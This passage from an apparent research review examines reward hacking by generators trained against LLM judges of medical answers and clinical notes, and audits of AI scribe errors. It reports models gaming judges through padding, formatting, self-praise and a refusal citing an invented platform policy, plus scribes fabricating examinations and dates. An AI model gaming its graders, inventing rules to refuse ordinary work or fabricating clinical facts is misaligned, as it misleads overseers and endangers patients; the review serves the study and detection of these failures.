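The model's 98.8% accuracy at recognising the correct note is less impressive than it seems. Gemini planted nearly five errors in each faulty note in the training data, and the researchers made the test notes the same way. A real scribe's draft might contain only one error, of a kind that Gemini did not plant.

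The model from Wang and colleagues correctly predicted which of three notes physicians preferred for 45 of 80 visits (56.2%), compared with 40 for Gemini Pro 1.5 as an ordinary LLM judge. However, they chose this version of their model by its results on the same 80 visits, and other versions scored as low as 35%. Its true advantage over an ordinary judge could therefore be close to zero.

Their study with nine physicians gives somewhat better support. Each version of the reward model picked the draft it rated best out of 2,000, and at least three physicians compared the picks without knowing which version had chosen them. The physicians preferred picks from versions that had done well on both tests over picks from versions that had done badly on both. Accuracy at predicting physicians' preferences seemed to matter more than accuracy at spotting planted errors. This shows that a better reward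 model picks better notes. It doesn't show how much better those notes are than an ordinary draft, because the study only compared picks from different reward models.

Wang and colleagues used the model only to choose among finished notes and left using it to train a generator for future work. They call for large-scale checks for overlooked errors and reward hacking before anyone uses the model in clinics.

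## Do stronger judges still reward style, length and boilerplate?

The judge that rewarded invented vital signs was a small model, and much better ones are available. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, which makes a large difference in training. But a generator trained against a strong judge can still learn to write longer and worse text, because the rubric rewards it or because the generator finds a trick that also fools strong models. Most of the evidence comes from medical questions, general instructions and trivia, not clinical notes.

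### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, with criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met.

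The researchers trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. On the base model's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria and the strong one 4.8%. The researchers identified these errors by comparing each judge with a panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded answers with the same rubrics but played no part in training.

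Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit. The table gives the share of these that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credits on medical questions were undeserved. Generators two and four times as large showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points.

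Training against the weak judge still raised the model's HealthBench score, from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, though it slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained against the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer only implied, or accepted a related statement in place of the required one. For example, if a criterion required a clinical note to give the new drug and the reason for the change, such a judge might give full credit to a note that names losartan but never mentions the cough that led to the change.

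Some of the strong judge's remaining errors may be the panel's mistakes instead. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Each combination of judge and subject also had only one training run, so small differences between runs mean little.

### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the trained model's answers with the base model's. For the medical model trained against the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% without it. A better judge can't fix this, because the panel models were already better judges and still favoured the trained model when they followed the rubric.

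The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics partly explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a healthcare provider. The model met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% afterwards.

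Many rubrics probably focus on what an answer should contain, because that is easier to list than all the ways it could go wrong. The researchers didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline, and they call their evidence correlational.

The panel's instructions for grading without the rubric also made it fairly hard for long answers to score well. The factual score depended on the number of false claims, and the panel had to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Answers that met more of the criteria for including things tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Whether such an answer is worse depends on its purpose, but for a clinical note the panel's standard seems right, because each false statement can mislead the next clinician, however many true ones surround it.

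The overall rating fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak judge on medical questions, and about a fifth as much on science questions.

The researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked. With the weak judge, the gap therefore showed when to stop training, even though the judge's own score kept rising. But the gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because it is measured using that rubric. With the strong judge, it kept shrinking to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the base model's answers when it graded without the rubric.

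### A note padded with normal findings

The doctor who saw the woman with the cough listened to her chest and examined nothing else. Suppose a scribe learns to add "Heart regular, no murmurs. Abdomen soft, non-tender. Gait normal." If the rubric gives credit only for examinations that took place, a judge that credits these lines has made an error. A stronger judge that checks the transcript should not give them points.

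If the rubric instead asks for "Physical examination findings by system", as the completeness rubric did, the judge is right to give the points. A stronger judge would give them too, perhaps more reliably, so the developer has to change the rubric.

The padding can also be true. Suppose the doctor did examine the heart, abdomen and gait, and the patient said no to a dozen questions about other symptoms. A note that lists all of this contains no fabrication, and a judge that checks every claim will approve it. But the next clinician might miss the ibuprofen among the normal findings. The rubric would need to deduct points for irrelevant detail, which is hard to define because normal findings sometimes matter, such as clear lungs in a patient with a cough.

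A developer can check whether the judge or the rubric is rewarding padding by regrading the padded notes with a stronger judge and the same rubric. If the scores fall, the first judge caused the inflated scores. If the scores stay high but clinicians who haven't seen the rubric prefer the shorter notes, the rubric is rewarding the padding.

### Judges that reason before they score

Another way to strengthen a judge is to have it write out its reasoning before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general instructions, such as writing an essay, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference reviewer was gpt-oss-120b, the strong judge in the previous experiment. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, used GRPO to train generators against those judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the generators' responses.

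| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha) | Did gpt-oss-120b also rate the trained generators highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 0.88 | No |
| 14B, scores directly, with rubrics | 0.90 | No |
| 8B, reasons first, did not learn from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.86 | No |
| 4B, reasons first, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.86 | Yes |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.89 | Yes |

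A judge's agreement before training didn't predict how training with it would turn out. Training with the highest-agreement judge led to reward hacking, while training with a lower-agreement judge less than a third of its size produced generators that gpt-oss-120b rated highly.

In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed. The generator, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade such writing. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a comment that the refusal was correct and clear, and an invented policy that banned this kind of essay. The researchers checked 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

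Rewriting the judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop gpt-oss-120b from rewarding it. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also rewarded it. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this generator's output over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Generators trained from two other base models did not do as well there, so the most extreme result may depend partly on the base model.

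The trick took a long time to appear. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster. A developer who tested a reasoning judge in a short training run might miss the problem.

If the researchers hadn't read the outputs, they would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved reward hacking. Any study that uses a stronger model as the reference reviewer runs a similar risk, so a finding that notes improved deserves more suspicion than a finding that they got worse. Reviewer errors that favor the generator would usually mask a decline, so the decline found in the experiment with invented vital signs is fairly believable.

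A clinician would notice at once if an AI scribe refused to write the note, but milder forms of self-assessment would look normal. Medical records often include sentences like "Medications reviewed and reconciled with the patient", which a judge may take as evidence of careful work whether or not the work took place.

### Formatting, self-praise and empathy

Formatting alone can sometimes lead a judge to accept wrong answers, even when it has been given the correct ones. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained to answer factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. At around step 400 of training, the model's judged accuracy on a separate set of questions rose sharply from about 5% to about 95%.

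The model had started writing headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". In a check on 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's responses as correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. About 85% of the responses that GPT-4o marked as correct did not contain it. Su doesn't explain why judged accuracy was so much lower in this check than on the training curve. Training had not improved the model's accuracy, since 8% of the base model's responses had contained the correct answer.

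GPT-4o gave nearly the same grades when it judged the answers five times, so its grading was not simply erratic. To test whether formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to the base model's answers without changing their content. Judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This is good evidence of a bias towards formatting, though GPT-4o might have corrected a few answers while reformatting them, and Su doesn't report checking for this.

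Only one of 16 training runs went wrong in this way. Su then replaced the long grading instructions, full of examples and special cases, with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. The problem did not return over many later runs. So a simpler question may help more than a stronger model, at least when the judge has a short correct answer to compare with.

A judge is less reliable when it doesn't have the correct answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained models on school maths problems, using their own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the models judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A judge of clinical notes is somewhere between these two cases, because it can check facts against the transcript but has no correct note to compare with.

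Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge. They added 0.5 points to any answer with one chosen feature: particular words, good wishes, praise for itself or a fixed format. This bonus is large, since they counted any answer that scored above 0.5 without it as a success. The generator learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The table gives the results for the health questions.

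| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Good wishes | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score below the base model's 42.8. The generator never learned to exploit the bonus for a fixed format on these questions, so a judge's bias does not always lead to reward hacking within a given training run.

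Generators found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Six successful cases are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that ordinary training makes good answers more common, and the feature spreads with them. Normal examination findings would fit this pattern because thorough notes usually contain more of them, so a scribe might find early that a judge rewards them.

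One possible defence is to stop good style from making up for bad content. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Doctor-R1*, a model trained to question and advise patients, not to write notes. A judge graded each of its turns on eight dimensions, including safety, medical accuracy, and empathy and clarity. The reward was normally a weighted sum of these grades, but a turn that fell below a minimum for safety got −1 whatever its other grades, and a turn that failed on reasoning or accuracy got −0.75.

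On a benchmark of medical conversations, the model's empathy score rose from 43.2 to 93.8, while its accuracy rose from 49 to 60. Five people without medical training also ranked its conversations first for empathy among five models, so the gain wasn't limited to an LLM judge's scores. The penalties prevent a warm but dangerous reply from scoring well if the judge recognises the danger, but they don't stop a reply that passes the minimum from gaining more points by adding another reassuring phrase.

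### How much of this applies to notes?

The finding about rubrics probably transfers best to clinical notes, because the incentive to include more doesn't depend on whether the text is an answer or a note. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including things in the medical question experiment, and all of it did in the completeness rubric for notes.

The growth in length is less certain to transfer. Oracle Health's generator, which lost points for unsupported claims, showed no obvious padding. Rubrics can also work well outside clinical notes. Zhang and colleagues report that theirs "substantially mitigate" overoptimisation.

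Factual errors should be easier to control in notes than in answers to general medical questions, because the judge can check a note against the transcript. The percentages don't carry over to notes, since they depend on the particular judge, rubric and amount of training.

### Using a documentation score as a reward

Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) come closer to clinical documentation in *ResidencyRL*. They trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated text consultations with a patient played by another model. After each consultation, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a diagnosis, a management plan and a SOAP note. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the documentation on all nine PDQI-9 items, and this score made up one ninth of the main reward.

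Style could raise the score on most of these items, going by their definitions:

| PDQI-9 items | How a note could score higher without better content |
|---|---|
| Organized, comprehensible, succinct | Clear headings and short, plain sentences may be enough. |
| Thorough | Stock normal findings make the note seem to cover more. |
| Useful, synthesized, internally consistent | A confident assessment can pass for understanding, and leaving out an awkward detail removes a contradiction. |
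| Accurate, up to date | Style should not help if the grader checks the note against the conversation and the record. |

The item on succinctness should discourage padding, but it was also the item that the Essen judge overrated most.

The reward penalises fabrication much more heavily than the average of its nine items would alone. That average runs from 0 to 3, so perfect documentation adds a third of a point. A separate judge call deducts 2 points, six times as much, if it finds invented clinical information. In Liévin and colleagues' example consultation, the objective part of the note says only "telehealth", with no invented examination. But the penalty applies only if the judge detects the invention, and it doesn't cover padding that is true.

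The documentation score reached its ceiling almost immediately in training. Once nearly every note gets top marks, the score has almost no influence on GRPO. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a generator is trained hard on PDQI-9 items.

The notes may have been excellent from the start, or the judge may have scored too leniently to distinguish better notes from worse ones. The comparison of the model before and after training covers diagnosis, management, communication and screening, but not documentation. Clinicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of 97 comparisons, but they were giving their overall clinical impression, not grading the notes. Having clinicians grade a few dozen of the notes on the same nine items would show whether the notes deserved the judge's top marks.

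## What do clinicians find when they check AI-written notes themselves?

Clinicians who check AI-written notes regularly find errors, but the published rates range from 1.5% of sentences to 47% of documents. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what the reviewers could compare the text with. The errors matter to patients whatever their cause, but they are poor evidence of reward hacking because vendors rarely disclose how they trained their AI scribes.

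### An audit of three commercial scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of three scribes already on the market. AI models did most of the checking, and clinicians reviewed samples of the results. The researchers ran 142 consultations through the scribes and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were between UK primary care clinicians and actors playing patients, 45 came from ACI-Bench, and the researchers wrote the other 40. In 30 of those 40, they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

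Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude and GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to. GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements, and 618 proposed errors remained.

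Of the 565 notes, 177 had at least one surviving finding (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0–35.6%), which is the source of the "one in three" figure. That figure counts a note with one finding the same as a note with 18, the highest number in the audit. Several searches could turn up the same mistake, so the 618 findings represent fewer distinct errors. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265, though another way of grouping the findings gives 352 to 529.

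The rate was 21% for one scribe and 40% and 42% for the other two, but the comparison isn't fair because the scribe with the lowest rate received a written transcript, while the others received an audio recording. That scribe also wrote two notes for each consultation, so it supplied half of all the notes and pulled the overall rate down.

The table gives the six largest groups of findings.

| Kind of error | Findings | Example |
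|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | The doctor prescribed up to two paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note halved the dose. |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | The recording of the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The doctor told the patient it was probably gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice without the diagnosis. |
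| Invented dates | 44 | The patient said "yesterday", and the note gave a calendar date. |
| Invented examinations | 42 | The doctor said on the telephone that an examination was impossible, and the note described a rash under "physical examination". |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | The patient still had to book a heart tracing, and the note said the clinic had done it that day. |

The scribes had no access to patient records. In a clinic, the record would usually supply the patient's name and sex, and the software would have the date of the visit. When invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

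In one consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb and wrist still, but immediately corrected the plan: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the scribes still recorded that the patient had received the spica. One wrote "Thumb spica applied", although the patient was getting a wrist brace.

This error didn't fit any category in the researchers' scheme, which they based on published classifications of scribe errors. The doctor did mention the splint but then withdrew that plan, and the scribes treated it as final. An LLM judge that checks each claim against the transcript could make the same mistake if it finds the words "thumb spica" and overlooks the correction. All 11 findings of this kind came from this one consultation and represent about two distinct errors, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

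### How clinicians checked the findings

Clinicians formally checked 33 of the 618 findings. A physician among the authors reviewed 21 of them, mixed with nine proposed errors that the AI panel had rejected. The physician didn't know which were which, and upheld 20 of the 21 findings. A clinician with no other role in the study then reviewed a different sample in the same way and upheld all 12 findings in it.

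The two clinicians also thought that all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were genuine. These came from 1,697 errors that the panel had rated highly important but rejected. The panel was therefore probably stricter than most clinicians would be, so "one in three" is more likely to be too low than too high by clinicians' standards.

The clinicians may also have been too agreeable. Together they accepted 45 of the 46 suggested errors they were shown, and people may be inclined to agree with a specific complaint about a note. The samples included no complaints that the researchers knew to be false, so the results don't rule this out.

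In a third sitting, the physician author reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, gave an opinion on eight, and agreed with the panel each time. The physician also graded the clinical importance of 20 facts, giving 14 the same grade as the AI models did and the other six a grade one level away.

Fox and colleagues did the audit at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so a high error rate is good for its business. They used none of its products in the audit, and they published the prompts, the findings and the panel's verdicts. They withheld the names of the scribes and the text of the notes, so nobody else can check the figure for a particular product.

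### How the review standard changes the rate

The researchers tested how much the "one in three" figure depended on the panel's instructions. They had Claude review 1,295 proposed errors from 115 of the notes again, this time with instructions to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went into the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
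|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same model found errors in either 28% or 97% of the same notes, depending on the instruction. Even with the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude did.

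Neither instruction gives the true rate. The higher figure includes many faults of presentation, such as text under the wrong heading. The strict panel accepted 4% of the proposed errors of that type, while Claude accepted 89% under the other instruction. A hospital might prefer the higher figure for estimating how much editing its clinicians will have to do, and the lower one if it is worried about indefensible errors. It can compare two vendors' error rates only if it knows that they used the same standard.

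### Why the audit found few omissions

Omissions made up 23% of the findings the panel kept. In the earlier audits Fox and colleagues use for comparison, human reviewers classed between 54% and 86% of errors as omissions. The share in the new audit may be lower because the panel rejected so many proposed omissions, rather than because the scribes left out less. The panel kept only 6.1% of the 1,284 omissions Claude proposed, compared with 24.6% of proposed fabrications.

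This difference makes sense given the instruction, because it is often defensible to say that a missing fact didn't belong in the note.

The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to classify the reasons behind 40 rejected omissions:

| Reason for rejecting the omission | Number out of 40 |
|---|---|
| The fact was not important | 17 |
| The fact appeared elsewhere in the note | 10 |
| This kind of note did not need the fact | 9 |
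| The panel was wrong to reject it | 3 |
| Nobody had stated the fact in the consultation | 1 |

GPT-5.5 had been on the panel, so it was partly reviewing its own decisions. The ten facts that appeared elsewhere are the most debatable group, because a doctor may not look in the section that contains them. The physician's check of the rejections included only three such cases, and the physician gave an opinion on one, so it provides almost no evidence about this group.

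The gap between the audits narrows when both results are given as the share of notes with omissions. In the new audit, 15.4% of notes had at least one surviving omission. In a pilot study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%.

### Why other studies report different rates

Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues had 50 doctors mark up AI-written notes sentence by sentence for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). Most of the researchers, including Asgari and Pimenta, worked at Tortus AI, a London company with a commercial interest in such notes.

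Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, studied 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise the emergency doctor's written note for each visit. Two resident physicians checked each summary, and a senior physician settled any disagreements they couldn't resolve themselves.

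| Study | What the reviewers compared the text with | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | The consultation transcript | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Williams and colleagues | The doctor's written note | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| Palm and colleagues | The recording and transcript | 31% of AI notes | Not counted separately |

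The lowest and highest figures for fabrications are closer than they look. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being fabricated, about 36% of 30-sentence notes will contain at least one fabrication. The true share would be somewhat lower because real errors tend to cluster in the same notes. The 3.45% figure for omissions also looks small because it is measured per transcript sentence, but it would mean three or four omissions in a visit with 100 sentences.

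The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Williams and colleagues used notes from which software had removed identifying information, and GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps. These filled gaps made up 15 of the 48 hallucinations they describe. Many of the rest were follow-up appointments or advice about when to return, which were often sensible but absent from the doctor's note. The researchers found no errors in 33% of the summaries. When they stopped counting the filled gaps and the invented follow-up and return advice, the share rose to 47%.

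Reviewers can find an omission only if the missing fact is in the source they check against. In the San Francisco study that source was the doctor's note, so a symptom the doctor hadn't written down could not count as an omission. A transcript is more complete, but it lacks anything the microphone or the transcription software missed. Fox and colleagues describe a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. The AI-written note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

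Even a good audio recording leaves out what people do silently. In a simulation that Fox and colleagues cite, scribes with video of the patient omitted almost nothing from medication histories, unlike scribes with only audio. A reviewer who listens to the recording is likely to miss the same facts as an audio-only scribe.

### How serious are the errors?

Most of the errors in the emergency summaries were minor. A senior emergency physician rated the potential harm of each from 0 (none) to 7 (death), and the average was 0.57. Omissions were more common than hallucinations and slightly more dangerous, with an average rating of 0.67 compared with 0.42.

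Three errors in the 100 summaries were more serious than the average and had the potential to cause permanent harm. GPT-4 left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye in one summary and the activation of the hospital's stroke team in another. In the third, it wrote that the patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine. The true diagnosis was in text that the software had removed, so this mistake might not have happened in normal use.

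By contrast, the AI models in the scribe audit graded 77% of the remaining findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect treatment or safety. This is compatible with the low average rating in San Francisco, because Williams and colleagues rated every error they found, whereas the scribe audit had discarded most of the unimportant ones before grading.

### What trials and hospital studies add

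Trials measure what happens in real clinics, but they usually measure accuracy less carefully than audits do. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The physicians with a scribe used it in about 15,000 visits over two months.

The researchers measured accuracy by surveying physicians, who rated on a five-point scale how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. The average rating was 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". The most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild.

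One mild event in 15,000 visits is reassuring about immediate harm, but the survey only includes errors that physicians noticed. If a note omits a drug allergy, the patient might not be harmed until another doctor prescribes the drug, possibly long after a two-month trial has ended.

*Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters*, a hospital study from September 2026, compared documentation time, note quality, and clinician and patient experience before and after several sites introduced a scribe. It reported a lower documentation burden. A better general quality score would not by itself mean that the notes had fewer errors.

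### Are clinicians' own notes better?

Palm and colleagues found that human notes had errors too. Their reviewers reported hallucinations in 20% of the notes that physicians had written from the recordings, compared with 31% of the AI notes. The difference of only 0.05 points in the average quality score conceals larger differences between items:

| Item (scored 1 to 5) | Physicians' notes | AI notes |
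|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Organized | 4.01 | 4.19 |
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Internally consistent | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |

The AI notes were more complete and better organised, but also longer and less accurate. All the researchers had ties to Suki, the company that makes the AI scribe that wrote them. The reviewers didn't know which notes the AI had written, which limits how much those ties could have influenced the scores.

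A larger problem is that a single physician wrote all the human notes in each specialty. In obstetrics and gynaecology, one reviewer preferred the physician's notes 88% of the time and the AI's 6%, while in cardiology, one reviewer preferred the AI's 70% of the time and the physician's 15%. With only five human writers, we can't easily tell how much these results depend on the AI scribe and how much on the physician it was compared with.

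Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, who were not testing their own product, found a clearer advantage for human notes. Respiratory Therapy reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and 30 blinded raters scored them. The human notes scored higher for every visit. The AI notes did worse even on thoroughness and organisation, where Suki's had done better. However, the study covered only five visits, and a scribe's strengths may depend on the kind of visit.

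In both comparisons, the human writers worked from recordings, away from the clinic. In *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, researchers at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa instead compared uncorrected AI notes with notes that clinicians had written by hand during 49 real encounters. The AI notes did better. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a clinician with other patients waiting probably writes a worse note than one taking part in a study. The handwritten notes are the more realistic comparison for a clinic deciding whether to buy an AI scribe.

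### What clinicians miss or disagree about

Expert review is the best available check on an LLM judge, but experts often disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether errors flagged in notes were real. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's coefficient, was 0.24, far below the 0.6 often called substantial. In another study they cite, two sets of PDQI-9 ratings of the same 220 emergency notes correlated at only 0.07.

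The much higher agreement in San Francisco may be mostly due to chance. The two reviewers there initially agreed on 91.9% of their judgements about omissions, but they seem to have judged each of a summary's ten sections separately, and most sections had no omission. If each had flagged a random 6% of sections, they would still have agreed 89% of the time. The final list of omissions therefore depends a good deal on how the reviewers settled their disagreements.

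Clinicians may also overlook errors they would accept as genuine if somebody pointed them out. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a vendor's AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. All the researchers worked for the vendor. The automated reviewer may have raised false alarms, so we can't conclude that the clinicians missed three quarters of the errors. But the result fits the blinded sittings, in which clinicians agreed that almost every error they were shown was genuine.

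Omissions are particularly hard to find without the recording. The doctor who saw the woman with the cough might remember the ibuprofen, but less reliably after seeing ten more patients. The physicians in the pilot study also reviewed notes from their own visits, and the researchers still thought 18% was probably an undercount.

A hurried reader can also miss fabrications in fluent text. "Chest clear" looks normal in a note about a cough, and an exact date looks like careful work. Fox and colleagues suspect that such errors often survive a clinician's review, but they didn't measure what clinicians catch before signing, and none of the other studies here measured it at ordinary working speed.

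Checking a note thoroughly takes up time that AI scribes are supposed to save. In the randomised trial, physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time in their notes than the control group, and physicians with DAX saved no significant amount of time. A physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* says the time saved now goes into reviewing the notes. If clinicians review faster to save more time, they will catch fewer errors.

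### Why these errors are not evidence of reward hacking

Some of the errors look like ones a generator would learn from training against the completeness judge. For example, a scribe that adds a physical examination to the note for a telephone consultation would earn points under "Physical examination findings by system". The AI notes in the study by Palm and colleagues were more thorough but less accurate than the physicians' notes, and training against the completeness judge could produce the same combination.

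But base models make such errors too, and some of the scribes' errors are evidence against reward hacking. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis, which a judge scoring completeness would have penalised. Fox and colleagues attribute the omission to the scribe's note format, because it happened with both templates they used.

Vendors rarely disclose what they rewarded in training. To show reward hacking, outsiders would need notes from before and after that training, which they usually can't get. Fox and colleagues couldn't even get version numbers for the three scribes. If the same scribe made more errors a year later, they wouldn't be able to tell whether the cause was training, a new template or a change in the speech recognition software.

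None of these studies had blinded physicians check a judge-optimised model's notes against the conversations and compare them with the base model's notes. The experiments with notes from before and after training used LLMs to grade them. The physicians in the study by Wang and colleagues and the clinicians who assessed *ResidencyRL* were answering different questions.

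## Can a few expert labels repair the judge before training?

Physicians can't grade every note that training produces, but they could grade a handful beforehand for the developer to use in correcting the judge. This recalibration failed in the completeness experiment when the graded notes came from the base model. Dandapanthula and colleagues got much better results from the same number of labels by grading notes from a generator that had already learned to exploit the judge.

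### Which notes should the experts grade?

In that experiment, one of the base model's 64 notes (1.6%) contained a severe fabrication. At that rate, a random sample of eight notes would contain no severe fabrications 88% of the time (0.984^8). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a developer would need physicians to review about 186 notes, which would take 31 hours at ten minutes a note.

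Experts can find severe fabrications by reading far fewer notes if the notes come from a model trained against the faulty judge. The generator trained against the original rubric put severe fabrications in 15 of its 64 notes. At that rate, eight notes have an 88% chance of including at least one. This approach requires an extra training run. The developer trains a generator against the faulty judge, has experts grade a few of its notes, corrects the judge, and then retrains from the base model.

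These notes can hide the opposite error, in which the judge marks down something good. The strict judge in the Augnito study rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had called it by its brand name, Zestril. A generator trained against that judge would learn to copy brand names. An expert reading its notes would then never see the judge reject a correct generic name, although the error would be obvious in ordinary notes.

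### How envelope sampling works

Dandapanthula and colleagues designed envelope sampling to find both kinds of error. It starts with notes from the judge-optimised model and favours the ones the model was unlikely to write.

Training on each scoring rule that might plausibly be the right correction of the judge would give a slightly different generator. The envelope assigns each possible note the highest probability that any of these generators gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A note is therefore likely to be picked for grading if some plausible correction would make it common.

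If q(x) is the probability of note x under the judge-optimised model, the envelope's weight for it, before rescaling, is

$$\frac{q(x)}{q(x)+(1-q(x))\,e^{-\beta\sigma}}$$

Here β is the optimisation pressure and σ is the most the judge might be underrating this note relative to the others. In the sycophancy task, which had only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, the judge-optimised model was wrong about 38% of the time. With the researchers' settings, βσ was 12, so both answers had weights of almost exactly 1 and envelope sampling picked each about half the time.

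The researchers sampled clinical notes from the judge-optimised model and accepted or rejected each at random, giving notes the model was less likely to write a higher chance of acceptance. They aimed to accept 80%, so most of the sampled notes were eligible for grading.

### What the theory guarantees

Let h be the expert's score for a note and r the recalibrated judge's score. The regret is how much worse a generator trained on r does than one trained directly on h, measured by the average expert score minus the usual penalty for distance from the base model. Assuming that training follows the exponential formula exactly, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

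$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\times C\times \mathrm{Var}(h-r)$$

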